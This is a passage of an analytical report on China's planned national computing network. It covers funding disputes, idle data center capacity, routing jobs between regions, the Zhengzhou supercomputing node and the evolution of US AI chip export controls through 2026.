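Local financing companies may still be tempted to build data centers because the Six Networks make such investment politically favoured. Fu Yu of the credit rating agency Dagong advises caution in *“六张网”与城投转型系列之二* (2026). Water companies have fairly steady customers, whereas a computing business has to find customers, get permission to use enough energy, keep up with new technology and employ specialists. The owner of a data center also has to pay interest and maintenance even if it is half empty. Fu thinks local financing companies are better suited to providing supporting facilities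 than to running computing networks as if they were ordinary municipal works.

Fu also points out that the government has not reserved its main sources of investment money for the Six Networks. These sources include the local special bonds, the policy-based instruments, the 800 billion yuan of ultra-long bonds and 755 billion yuan from the central budget. A computing project has to qualify for this money and compete with other eligible projects.

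### What companies spent in 2026

The available company figures for 2026 show rapid growth in spending. China Mobile spent 15.6 billion yuan on its computing network in the first half of the year, up from 9.1 billion a year earlier, according to CCTV's *利好！40000亿元！投资机会来了* (2026). China Unicom's investment in computing rose by more than 80% and China Telecom's by more than 97%. The largest reported sum came from Tencent, a private firm, whose capital spending reached 52.8 billion yuan in the second quarter alone, up 176%, mostly for data centers and GPU clusters. CCTV also reports that capital spending on computing rose 75% at Alibaba and 201% at Baidu, but gives no amounts.

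Tencent spent more than three times as much in three months as China Mobile did in six, though the figures are not fully comparable because Tencent's covers all its capital spending and China Mobile's covers only its computing network. At that rate, Tencent would spend about 211 billion yuan a year, just over half the draft plan's average yearly spending, which doesn't include Tencent's.

China Mobile, by contrast, would spend about 31 billion yuan a year at its first-half rate. If the state carriers are to operate most of the data centers in a plan that costs 400 billion yuan a year, they will need to spend far more or receive large amounts of outside money. One of China Mobile's current projects, a center for more than 1,000 servers in the eastern city of Taizhou, costs 1 billion yuan, and the draft plan's budget would pay for 2,000 centers at that price.

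CCTV counts more than 150 data center projects worth at least 100 million yuan each in the first seven months of 2026. In August, Inner Mongolia signed agreements for 13 computing projects worth a combined 136.1 billion yuan. Such agreements often take years to lead to spending, and some never do.

### Can both accounts of the funding be true?

NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi described the funding very differently from Bloomberg. Presenting the 4 trillion yuan estimate, he said computing relies mainly on enterprise investment and would create "enormous room for private investment", according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). National Business Daily's Chinese account also distinguishes enterprises, which include state-owned companies, from private investors.

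Both accounts can be true if the draft plan is only part of the network, but only if government spending falls within a narrow range. Hou Yu forecasts that companies will provide more than 70% of the 4 trillion yuan investment, which leaves less than 1.2 trillion for everyone else, including the state. To be the main funder of the draft plan, the state would have to provide more than 1 trillion of the plan's 2 trillion yuan. The government would therefore have to spend between 1 and 1.2 trillion yuan on the whole network and put almost all of it into the draft plan.

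The accounts from Bloomberg's sources and the NDRC are easier to reconcile if they classify the same money differently. For example, if the government gives China Mobile bond money as capital and the company uses it to build a data center, Bloomberg's sources could reasonably call this state funding, while the NDRC could reasonably record it as enterprise investment. Such differences are common because of the language used in Chinese policy. The translator of the 2025 guidelines notes that even "social capital", which sounds private, includes money from state-owned companies and state banks.

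Tencent's spending already makes it unlikely that the government would pay for most of China's AI data centers. If Bloomberg's sources meant that it would, the accounts would conflict. The more modest claim, that the state would mainly fund a network run by its own carriers, remains plausible, but nobody has published a budget for it. The first real test may come in March 2027, when the government presents its bond plans to the legislature, because state funding on this scale would be hard to fit into the current bond programme.

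## How would a national computing network work?

Many Chinese data centers are partly idle, while AI companies complain that they cannot get enough chips. Officials hope the national computing network will let these companies use the idle capacity.

Local governments are responsible for much of the idle capacity. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina that they raced to build data centers to meet digitalisation targets, often with little regard for demand or the local power supply. Regions bought different equipment and followed different standards, which produced what a Xinhua feature in Guiyang Daily (2026) calls "computing islands".

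### How much capacity is idle?

The available utilisation figures come mostly from company executives, and they measure different things. Xia Lixue, who runs the computing company Infinigence, told China Securities Journal (2026) that China's AI data centers average less than 60% utilisation. Fang Lei, the chairman of its competitor DataCanvas, told the newspaper that, apart from foundation model developers, most customers struggle to use more than 20% of their GPU capacity in a single application. He compared them to someone who rents a car for a month and drives it for two or three days.

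The two figures are compatible. A data center can rent out every chip, and so look full to its owner, while the customers leave the chips idle most of the time. Both men also sell services meant to fix the problem, so they have an interest in making it look serious.

The lowest reported utilization is in western China, where many data centers that companies built in the early 2020s were idle or running at 20% to 30% of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top chipmaker warns that rushed AI data center capacity could remain* (2026). Their owners had expected orders from state companies and government offices, but demand fell short. The state carriers, which would run most of the sites in the draft plan, also have trouble filling their AI data centers. Guang Yang of the research firm Omdia says in Tomás's *China's reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem* that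 these centers are less busy than competitors' sites with Nvidia chips, but he gives no percentage.

Schaefer also cites a "cloud utilization rate" of 28% in China, against about 60% in the United States, to show that Chinese state companies and agencies prefer to keep their own servers. The rate therefore seems to measure how widely organisations have adopted cloud services, and is weak evidence of how busy the chips are.

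### Eight hubs, ten clusters and three power zones

The government first tried to choose better locations for data centers. Under "East Data, West Computing", which began in 2022, it designated hubs both in big markets, such as the area around Beijing, and in places with cheap power, such as Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia. But cheap power did not bring enough customers. In 2023, the NDRC, MIIT and three other bodies issued guidance on connecting the sites into one national network.

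The current layout has eight hubs, ten clusters and three zones for coordinating computing with electricity. A hub is a region, and a cluster is a smaller area within it where data centers are concentrated. MIIT's plan for 2026 to 2030 adds regional sites and small "edge" sites close to users, according to China Daily's *Connecting nation's computing networks* (2026).

Some places do well because they are close to customers. Langfang, an hour's drive from Beijing, has 36 data centers that serve companies such as Huawei and JD.com (Xiong, *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities*, 2026). Lichuan, a mountain city in Hubei, has cool air and cheap hydropower, and its AI data center serves a neighboring ground station that processes satellite data. A single project under construction in Qingyang, Gansu, has a planned capacity of 108 EFLOPS, about 5% of national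 intelligent computing capacity in June 2026.

By March 2026, 145 trunk cables served the hubs. Data took no more than 20 milliseconds to travel between any two hubs, or from any province to a hub.

### One job's path through the network

A start-up incubated by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used a city-run platform in Shenzhen to train a large model on computers in Guizhou. The example comes from a 2026 report on computing services by CAICT, a state-backed research institute. The report gives few details of the job, but official designs describe the steps such a job would follow.

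First, the data center in Guizhou registers its capacity. Under MIIT's 2025 action plan for linking computing resources, each pool of computers receives a code that records its owner, industry, location, type and specification. CAICT compares the code to a web address. The official construction plan for the network's nodes also provides for gateways that report on operations in real time, so a platform should have current data on a data center's activity as well as a record of its equipment.

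The start-up then describes what it needs, and the platform looks for a match. Shenzhen's platform draws on more than 130 pools across the country and compares their performance, location, network connections and price. A similar platform in Hubei lets customers prioritize cost, speed, security, network delay or green electricity.

Next, a telecom carrier moves the start-up's data to Guizhou. MIIT is promoting a technique called remote direct memory access, in which one computer reads or writes another's memory without involving that computer's operating system. This saves time and leaves the processors free for other work.

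To run the job, the platform reserves chips in Guizhou and loads the start-up's program onto them, usually in a "container", a package that includes the supporting software. The network then sends the finished model back to Shenzhen.

Finally, the start-up pays, usually by the card-hour, meaning one AI chip for one hour. Card-hours work poorly in a national market because an hour on a slow chip is worth less than an hour on a fast one. DataCanvas charges for the amount of calculation instead. Its unit is 312 trillion operations a second for one hour, which matches an Nvidia A100 at 16-bit precision. Fang says one smaller company with irregular traffic paid about 2 million yuan in a year this way, when an ordinary rental contract would have started at tens of millions. Inference services often charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes.

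Little of China's capacity is available in this way so far. CAICT says the national platform has gathered more than 100 EFLOPS under the common codes. That is roughly 5% of the 1,882 EFLOPS China had in March 2026. In Sichuan, China Mobile registered 0.54 EFLOPS, and the platform's sales page attracted a little over ten customers.

A separate national monitoring platform covers far more, about 70% of the country's AI computing. It shows officials where the computers are and how busy they are, but it does not let a customer in Shenzhen use them.

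### What would happen by 2028?

MIIT's action plan has the same target year as the draft plan, 2028, but its goal is vague. The ministry wants public computing power to be "basically" interconnected by then, but does not define the term or give a percentage. It plans to start with pilot projects and common standards and build a network later. It also asked for rules on measuring, pricing and trading computing power.

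TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan* presents the 2028 date as an acceleration, since the Six Networks programme had aimed for a nationwide computing network by 2030. If Bloomberg's sources were referring to MIIT's goal, the drafters may have brought the schedule forward very little.

Gao Wen, the engineer who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, expects a much slower process. In China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026), he divides the work into three stages. The first is a live database of computing resources, which was about 70% complete in July 2026. In the second, he expects the network to begin coordinating jobs among selected participants over the following five years, at first within companies or between partners. In the last stage, which he thinks could take one or two decades, jobs would move freely among providers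 without users knowing where they run.

Gao's timetable and the 2028 goal are compatible if "interconnected" means something modest. By 2028, most public data centers could have codes, standard connections and a listing on a platform, but customers would still have to choose a provider and probably adapt their software.

Commercial interests may delay the last stage more than technical problems do. Data centers have different owners and business models, and Cao Zhennan, who helps run the National Supercomputing Internet, told China Securities Journal in 2025 that these differences could be harder to overcome than the technical ones. A half-empty data center gains customers by joining a shared platform, but Alibaba or Tencent already has plenty of customers, so it would gain much less and might lose some to a cheaper competitor.

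### What can distant data centers share?

The NDRC and other agencies are promoting links of 400 and 800 gigabits a second between the hubs and the places that need computing. A 400-gigabit link can carry 50 gigabytes a second. The table shows how long typical transfers would take if one customer had the whole link and it ran at full speed.

| What crosses the link | Size | How often | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
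| Text for training, about 10 trillion words | 60 terabytes | Once | 20 minutes |
| A large video collection | 1 petabyte (1,000 terabytes) | Once | 5.6 hours |
| A finished model with 100 billion parameters | 200 gigabytes | Once per site | 4 seconds |
| Corrections to that model during training | 200 gigabytes | Every step | 4 seconds |
| A user's question of 1,000 words | 6 kilobytes | Every request | Almost none, plus up to 20 milliseconds' delay |

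Moving the data once is therefore rarely an obstacle on a fast link. But on an ordinary business connection of 1 gigabit a second, the video collection would take three months to transfer. Faster lines are getting cheaper. Fang says renting a 100-gigabit line between Jinan and Beijing cost more than 1 million yuan a year two years ago and now costs 200,000 to 300,000.

Training one model at two sites is harder because the sites must exchange data throughout training. Suppose each site has its own copy of the 100-billion-parameter model and spends ten seconds on the arithmetic for each step. The sites then pool their corrections, which takes another four seconds. Training would take 40% longer unless engineers could overlap the arithmetic with the transfer. Adding more links would help. Exchanging corrections less often would also help, but the copies would diverge between exchanges, and each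 step might improve the model less.

Splitting a single copy of the model between two hubs is far worse. A model computes in successive stages, called layers, and chips that share a layer have to exchange results before the next layer can begin. With 100 layers and four exchanges per layer, each training step would need 400 exchanges. At 20 milliseconds each, the delay alone would add eight seconds to every step, and more bandwidth would not reduce it. Inside a rack, where an exchange might start within ten microseconds, the 400 delays would total at most four milliseconds.

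Sites in the same region have a better chance of training together. CAICT reports that China Telecom and Huawei ran a training job over about 100 kilometres with a delay of 1.1 milliseconds. Light takes about 1 millisecond to travel that distance through fibre and back, so if the figure is for a round trip, nearly all of the delay was unavoidable. Huawei also claims that its optical equipment preserves more than 98% of computing efficiency over long distances, though China Securities Journal does not report the distance or the type of work.

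Fang is more optimistic, arguing that Chinese companies can make up for weaker chips by linking many small data centers, which could then support large-scale training. This may work for sites a short drive apart, or for training methods that rarely need to exchange data between sites. But ten data centers that are far apart and have 1,000 chips each are a poor substitute for one with 10,000, and are much better suited to training ten separate models.

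Most inference also suits remote sites, since a model takes far longer to generate an answer than the network takes to deliver it. Film rendering, scientific simulations and overnight document processing can go wherever computing is cheapest, if the data is easy to move. But cloud gaming usually needs a total delay below 20 milliseconds, according to CAICT, and transmission to a distant hub could take that long by itself. One Chinese battery maker inspects each photograph of its products within ten milliseconds and keeps the computers close to its production line.

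Some data also has to stay where it is for legal or security reasons. Dowson Tong, who heads Tencent's cloud business, points out that computing power in the north is of limited use for data in the south, because moving the data that far wastes resources. He says matching jobs to computers is far more complicated than outsiders imagine, even within one company.

### Moving software between chips

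Connecting two data centers does not ensure that they can run the same program. Software for Nvidia's chips usually relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which other companies' chips cannot run directly. Chinese chip designers have their own systems, which differ from one another. CAICT says a company that moves a model between chip makers often has to rewrite large amounts of code. Xia counts more than ten types of chip in Chinese data centers, with different software and communication methods.

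This limits what a platform can do with spare capacity. A customer's program that runs only on Nvidia chips can't use 1,000 idle Huawei chips until somebody adapts it. That work may be worthwhile for a model that will serve millions of users for months, but it almost never is for a job of a few hours.

MIIT wants developers to create common software libraries and package programs so they can move between chips. It also wants chips from different makers to train one model together, in clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. That is much more ambitious than sending separate jobs to separate sites. Even with compatible software, fast chips have to wait for slow ones at every step unless engineers divide the work carefully. Cao's group has chosen an easier order for the supercomputing network, connecting machines of the same design first and different ones later.

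### Wind and solar power

Data centers used almost twice as much electricity in 2025 as the Three Gorges Dam generates in a year. To meet growing demand, officials want new data centers near large wind and solar plants, a policy they call "computing-electricity coordination".

In Zhongwei, Ningxia, four dedicated lines connect a 500-megawatt solar plant to nearby data centers. Wang Kun, a manager at China Mobile, estimates that the site spends 100 million yuan a year less on electricity than it would on the east coast. Inner Mongolia offers green electricity at about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, according to Xinhua, and outside air can cool the buildings there for nearly ten months a year. A data center that draws a constant 100 megawatts saves about 88 million yuan a year for every 0.1 yuan cut from the price per kilowatt-hour.

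Solar plants produce nothing at night, and a 500-megawatt plant may average only about 100 megawatts over a year, so the data centers also need the grid, batteries or another source of power. Officials also want to schedule computing jobs by how flexible their power use is, for example by running batch jobs when the sun shines. An expensive chip earns nothing while it waits for cheap electricity, so waiting makes most sense for older chips and for data centers with spare capacity.

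Inner Mongolia can also send data to Beijing within five milliseconds, so it can handle some delay-sensitive work that hubs farther away could not.

### The Zhengzhou node

The largest working example of the approach is in Zhengzhou, in central China, the core site of the National Supercomputing Internet. This platform, backed by the science ministry, sells computing time and software from many centers. The site began trial operation on February 5, 2026 with more than 30,000 domestic chips and reached 60,000 in April, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). It formally opened in July and can offer customers more than 100,000 AI chips, according to Global Times in *China's national supercomputing internet 'core node' goes online* (2026).

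The server maker Sugon supplied the system, which also runs the high-precision calculations that scientists need for simulations. The chips sit in a clear liquid that boils as it absorbs their heat. Li Bin, a senior vice president at Sugon, told China Securities Journal that going from 10,000 to 100,000 chips was much harder than multiplying by ten, because one weak part can slow the whole machine. Sugon designed its own 400-gigabit internal network for the system.

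The node also sends customers' jobs to other centers. By the end of 2025, before the node opened, the platform had more than a million users and had handled up to 1.03 million jobs in a day, according to *国产算力,撑起AI产业脊梁* (Yang, 2026). This is much stronger evidence of demand than the handful of customers in Sichuan. But small scientific jobs are easy to distribute, and handling many of them does not show that the platform could spread the training of one large model across the country. The builders in Zhengzhou put 100,000 chips in one place for large models.

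Cao's claim that the site's computing power equaled a fifth to a quarter of China's total for 2025 needs caution. A fifth of the official intelligent computing total would be about 318 EFLOPS. With the 30,000 chips then installed, that would be more than 10 PFLOPS per chip, over thirty times the rate of an A100. Cao must have used a different total or a different numerical precision.

Claims about utilisation are also hard to check. Cao said centers on the platform raised their utilisation by an average of 40% in 2024. That figure could be relative or in percentage points, so a center that started at 50% could have reached 70% or 90%. A Sugon executive later claimed that shifting work between centers and away from busy hours had taken the whole network from below 50% to full load. He was probably describing its busiest periods, because a network that was always full would have no room for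 urgent jobs.

### Will anyone use the new capacity?

Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of the foundry SMIC, warned in February 2026 that AI companies were building too quickly. He told analysts that they wanted "10 years' worth of data centre capacity" in a year or two, though what the data centers would do "hasn't been fully thought through". *China's top chipmaker warns rushed AI capacity could sit idle* (Gao Yuan, 2026) reports that Zhao compared the boom to building high-speed rail stations and highways long before the traffic arrives. His warning is somewhat more credible because SMIC profits from the construction.

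Demand has grown since then, with China's daily token use rising from 100 billion at the start of 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026. Goldman Sachs expects global token use to grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030. Tencent would have spent more on computing in 2025 if it could have bought enough GPUs, and Tong said in June that no chip supplier he knew of could meet the demand.

SMIC's own results don't settle Zhao's concern. The company's second-quarter profit rose by 262%, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026), and Zhao credited AI demand. SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity, and TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026) reports him as saying that production was far above earlier expectations. These figures show only that customers are ordering chips. If companies were building too many data centers,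 SMIC would be just as busy until they stopped.

The token figures are better evidence because they measure use, but they don't show that the new sites will fill up. ByteDance's Doubao model handled more than 120 trillion tokens a day in March, about 86% of the national total if both counts use the same method. ByteDance decides where its models run, so its growth helps the state carriers' data centers only if it rents space or chips from them. Yang, the Omdia analyst, suggests that the carriers start with customers the government can influence, such as hospitals, transport systems and city authorities. The western data centers of the early 2020s also depended on public-sector customers and attracted too few of them.

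## Is the plan a response to US export controls?

US export controls probably explain much of the draft plan's 80% domestic share, but not why China wants a national computing network. Chinese officials were moving computing work to regional hubs before Washington first broadly restricted AI chips in October 2022. Even before that, they had wanted the country to use Chinese chips, but most buyers chose Nvidia while they could still get its best products.

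The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls. A company that wants to sell a controlled product to China must apply to BIS for a licence. For the most advanced chips, BIS has a "presumption of denial", meaning it normally refuses.

### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

The rule of October 7, 2022 applied to chips that reached two thresholds, one for arithmetic and one for the speed of their links to other chips. To score a chip's arithmetic, BIS multiplies the trillions of operations it can do each second by the bit length of the numbers it uses. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, just over the threshold of 4,800. It does twice as many with 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score, so a seller can't lower the score by choosing a different precision.

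The threshold for links between chips was 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon made two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that did AI arithmetic as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links. Chinese companies could buy them without a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap a year later. It dropped the link threshold and kept the arithmetic score, renaming it total processing performance (TPP). It also began to count performance per square millimetre, so that companies could not get around the limit by combining many small, dense chips.

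| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H20 | About 2,400 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No licence until April 2025 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Licence needed |

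In guidance from May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they also need a licence to supply these chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going.

Both rules also restricted chipmaking tools, because a ban on finished chips would achieve less if Chinese factories could make the chips themselves. The 2022 rule covered equipment for factories that make advanced processors and memory, and barred Americans from supporting those factories without a licence. In 2023, BIS added more types of equipment and extended the licence requirement to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

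### Memory and foreign factories

In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips depend on. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it, so a rule limited to American exports would have had little effect. BIS therefore used a foreign direct product rule, which controls goods made abroad with American technology. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) also covered more chipmaking tools, and BIS added about 140 names to its Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods.

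A Chinese company can also design a chip and order it from a foreign foundry such as TSMC. A rule from January 2025 requires foundries to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data center chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

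### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rule. It scored far below the TPP limit but had fast memory, and memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed in inference. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 as well, because Chinese buyers might use the chip in supercomputers.

The US government changed course that summer. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and a similar AMD chip in China in return for licences. Lawyers questioned the deal because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. At the end of the month, the government had still not put the deal into a regulation.

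In December 2025, President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) made the legal change in January, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not.

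To get a license, exporters must certify that American customers have enough supply, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The text in the Federal Register caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped for use in the United States. The chips come from TSMC in Taiwan and incur a 25% tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China. The government thus collects its share as an import tax, which the Constitution allows.

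### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centers abroad. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, uses Nvidia chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese customers. The company is also suspected of diverting chips into China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this kind of rental in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides Chinese companies with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million.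 About 760 H200s would reach that threshold, and the 25,000 A100s in Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 would provide about ten times that much.

An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among connected sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", according to Morrison Foerster. The rule also applies if an operator starts serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Operators that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies.

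The remote access rule came five months after Bloomberg's article, so it cannot have caused the draft plan. It could still increase demand for data centers in China if companies such as ByteDance have to move work back there.

### What Congress may add

Congress was close to making some of the controls law in early December 2026. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed but had not yet released the final text. The full House had earlier passed one version of the defence bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

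The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for exported advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking tools from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, after giving allied governments 150 days to tighten their own rules. Beijing denounced the three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

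### The case that the controls caused the plan

China's last two five-year plans allow a rough comparison of policy before and after the US export controls. Paul Triolo writes in DigiChina that officials drafted the 14th plan before the main semiconductor controls and treated chips as part of ordinary industrial modernisation. In the 15th, they put much more emphasis on breaking technological bottlenecks and keeping control of critical technologies. In the same forum, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute highlights the aim of "self-reliant, controllable" inputs for AI. Mei Danowski, who writes about Chinese cybersecurity, links the plan's call for "secure and reliable" technology to an effort to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

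But generative AI also took off between the two plans. Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan and six in the old one. China would have needed many more AI chips in 2026 even if the US had never restricted them, so comparing the plans cannot separate the effects of the controls from those of the AI boom. The boom explains the scale of construction better than it explains the preference for Chinese suppliers, since a government that only wanted computing power quickly would have welcomed Nvidia's chips.

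Kendra Schaefer thinks the controls influenced the network as well. In her view, they are pushing Beijing to get more out of the hardware it already has, which is one purpose of the network. She argues that the state can do little to speed up chip engineering but can organise infrastructure.

Changes in US rules also give Chinese buyers a practical reason to prefer domestic chips. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 to comply with the rules of the time, and Washington later restricted all three. It then allowed the H20 again, and later a much better chip. If a data center operator expects a 20% chance each year that Washington will cut off a particular chip, the chance of buying it for five years without interruption is only 33%. An interruption would leave the operator with two types of chips and software that may run on only one of them. A somewhat slower Chinese chip could therefore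 be the safer choice for a project that lasts as long as the draft plan.

### Older reasons

China sought self-reliance in technology long before the US chip controls. In 2006, the government aimed to reduce dependence on foreign technology to 30% or less by 2020. It set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, and in 2015 its Made in China 2025 plan set a target of 70% domestic content in core components and materials by 2025. US restrictions on Huawei, which began in 2019, made self-reliance more urgent but came after these goals were set.

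Yet Chinese technology companies kept buying large numbers of American AI chips until the controls stopped them, so a general wish for self-reliance can't fully explain an 80% requirement. Chinese chips have also improved since 2022, which makes such a requirement more practical, although the controls may have contributed to the improvement by sending customers to Chinese designers.

The network has even less to do with the controls. China launched "East Data, West Computing" in February 2022, eight months before the first broad AI chip rule. Officials wanted to use cheap western power, ease the pressure on eastern cities, and bring investment to poorer provinces. Schaefer's explanation fits the later work on finding and sharing idle AI chips better than it fits the original choice of hubs.

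The Six Networks programme also has an economic purpose unrelated to chips. Xinhua described it in 2026 as a way to raise domestic demand and stabilise growth, and most of the planned money is for infrastructure such as water, electricity and pipelines. Data centers also serve this purpose by creating work for builders, electrical equipment makers and server manufacturers. Buying from Chinese suppliers keeps more of that spending in the country, so the economic motive also supports a high domestic share.

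Without export controls, China would probably still be building a national computing network with state money and favouring companies like Huawei. But officials would have found it much harder to justify excluding Nvidia from most of the network while its chips were better and readily available.

### Why Beijing held back the H200

US export controls do not seem to be China's only reason for wanting domestic chips. Beijing restricted purchases of the American H200 even though Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Bloomberg reported on June 9 that shipments had not begun.

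Beijing relaxed its position slightly in July. It told some companies they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s but had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do, according to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026). The total might be below 200,000 chips, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, or up to a million if all ten companies got that many. On these figures, Beijing would have admitted at most about a fifth of what Washington was prepared to license.

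ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). In November, about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if those chips had US licences, they needed only Beijing's approval to enter the mainland.

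Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not give a reason, so the halt is weak evidence about either government's policy.

Beijing's restrictions show that it was willing to give up available computing power to protect the market for Chinese chips. A few more American licences are therefore unlikely to persuade it to drop the 80% share. Beijing responded similarly to the H20. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip in July 2025, just as Washington was preparing to allow sales again. The guidance limiting state-funded data centers to domestic chips also came to light after the H20 deal.

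The H200 episode does not rule out that the controls influenced the plan. Washington was offering an older chip, in limited numbers, under a policy it could reverse, and Beijing had already seen it reverse course on the H20. Chinese officials may also have hoped for better terms if they waited. A lasting offer of Blackwell chips would be a better test, but Washington has not made one.

Beijing's refusal did not mean that Chinese companies had enough chips. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export control lawyer, told Feng that domestic products were unlikely to fill the gap soon. By late October, an unofficial seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

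### Do the controls help or hinder Chinese self-reliance?

Opponents of tighter controls argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. The chipmakers can spend the revenue on better designs, and software developers have a reason to move away from Nvidia's CUDA. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, opposes adding chip controls to the defence bill because he thinks they would harm the American industry.

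Supporters of export controls answer that customers do little to help a chipmaker that cannot increase production. China lacks the best chipmaking tools and enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a ban on Nvidia's chips leaves Chinese AI companies short of computing power. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington of claiming that it wants to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China can exploit.

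The disagreement depends largely on whether factory capacity or demand limits Chinese chip production. Suppose Chinese companies want 100 units of computing power and domestic factories can supply 40. If the US lets Nvidia sell them another 30, the companies get 70, and the Chinese factories still sell everything they make. A ban would cut the total to 40 without helping those factories produce more that year. But if the factories could make 100 units, Nvidia's 30 would take sales from them, and a ban would help them grow.

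In 2026, China looked closer to the situation where supply is scarce. SMIC's factories were nearly full in the second quarter, although they make many other chips besides AI processors, and the price of H200 servers suggests that buyers could not easily find substitutes. For now, the controls therefore probably leave China with less computing power than it would have without them. The longer-term effect could differ because high prices and guaranteed customers encourage investment in new factories. Developers who adapt their software to Huawei's chips during a shortage may also stay with them afterwards.

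An older case shows how hard this effect is to measure. In 2015, the United States refused to let Intel supply processors for an upgrade to Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. A year later, another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with Chinese processors. Chinese engineers had been developing that family of processors since the 2000s, so the refusal may have sped up their work only slightly, even though it appeared to backfire.

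Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, argued in 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips to keep its developers dependent on American technology. That cannot work if Beijing limits imports of Nvidia's H200. Such limits would also protect Chinese chipmakers from Nvidia, so a US ban on the H200 would add less to their sales than critics of the ban fear.

The controls on chipmaking tools matter more in that case, and they still have large gaps. ASML has told investors that China will provide about 20% of its revenue this year, Faisal reports. Chinese factories can't buy its most advanced machines, but they can make AI chips on some older ones, with more steps and more waste. The MATCH Act would tighten restrictions on selling and servicing this equipment, but negotiators have already softened it. ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

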